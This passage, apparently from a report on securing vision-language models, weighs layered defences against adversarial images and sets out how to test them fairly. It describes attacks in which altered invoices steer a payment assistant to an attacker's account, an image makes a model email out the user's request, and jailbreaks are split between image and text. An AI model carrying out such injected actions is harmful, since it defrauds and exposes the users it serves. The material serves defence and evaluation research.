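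Each layer of detection should cover something the others can't. Transcribing the text in an image lets a text filter check it for instructions, but causes more false alarms. The model's internal signals can reveal a harmful request split between image and text. A consistency check can catch a description of the wrong scene.

None of these would reliably protect an assistant that reads photographed invoices and pays them. An attacker could change the account number on an invoice. The transcript would contain no instructions, the request would not look harmful, and CLIP would score the picture as a good match for "an invoice".

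The operator can limit the damage by allowing payments only to accounts the user has already approved. This works however the attacker altered the image, because it doesn't depend on detecting the alteration. A similar restriction would work against one of the attacks Zhang and colleagues tested, which made a VLM write an email command containing the user's private request. Once the model has read an untrusted image, software outside it would block outgoing messages unless the user approved them.

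Under such limits, an assistant may ask for approval so often that it becomes tedious and users start approving everything. The limits also don't help when the answer itself is harmful, as with a false description of a traffic light or instructions for making a weapon.

### A fair test

A fair test of a layered system gives the attacker full knowledge of every layer, including its weights, its thresholds and how it makes random choices. The attacker shouldn't know the outcomes of those choices in advance, since a real attacker wouldn't. The attacker then optimizes against the whole system at once, because an image that fools each layer separately may not fool them together, or vice versa.

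Robustness tests also need to run the attack for enough steps. Hossain and Imteaj tested a targeted attack on 20 image-text pairs for 1,000 and 20,000 steps. With more steps, its success rate rose from 55% to 100% against the original CLIP encoder and from 0% to 15% against TeCoA. The shorter test alone would have made TeCoA look unbreakable. Researchers can check for a weak attack by raising the perturbation budget until the attacker may replace the entire image. If the attack still fails, they should look for a problem with it before crediting the defence.

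The test should include perturbations at more than one budget, patches, readable words, suffixes, and requests split between image and text. The system fails on a goal if any of these attacks achieves it. If five forms of attack each succeed on 10% of goals, independently of one another, testing each one separately would make the system look 90% secure, but an attacker who can try all five would succeed on 41% of goals.

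The false-positive rate should be fixed for the whole system before the attacks begin, using clean images like those the service receives, including many screenshots, receipts, memes and charts. Measuring a low rate takes many images. If a detector raises no alarms on 1,000 clean images, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 3,000 false alarms per million. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean images with no alarms. The tests of MirrorCheck and of Liang and colleagues' jailbreak detector used 1,000 or fewer.

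The number of attacks tested matters because an attacker who can send the same model thousands of images needs only one to work. Schlarmann and colleagues found no successes in 150 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2%.
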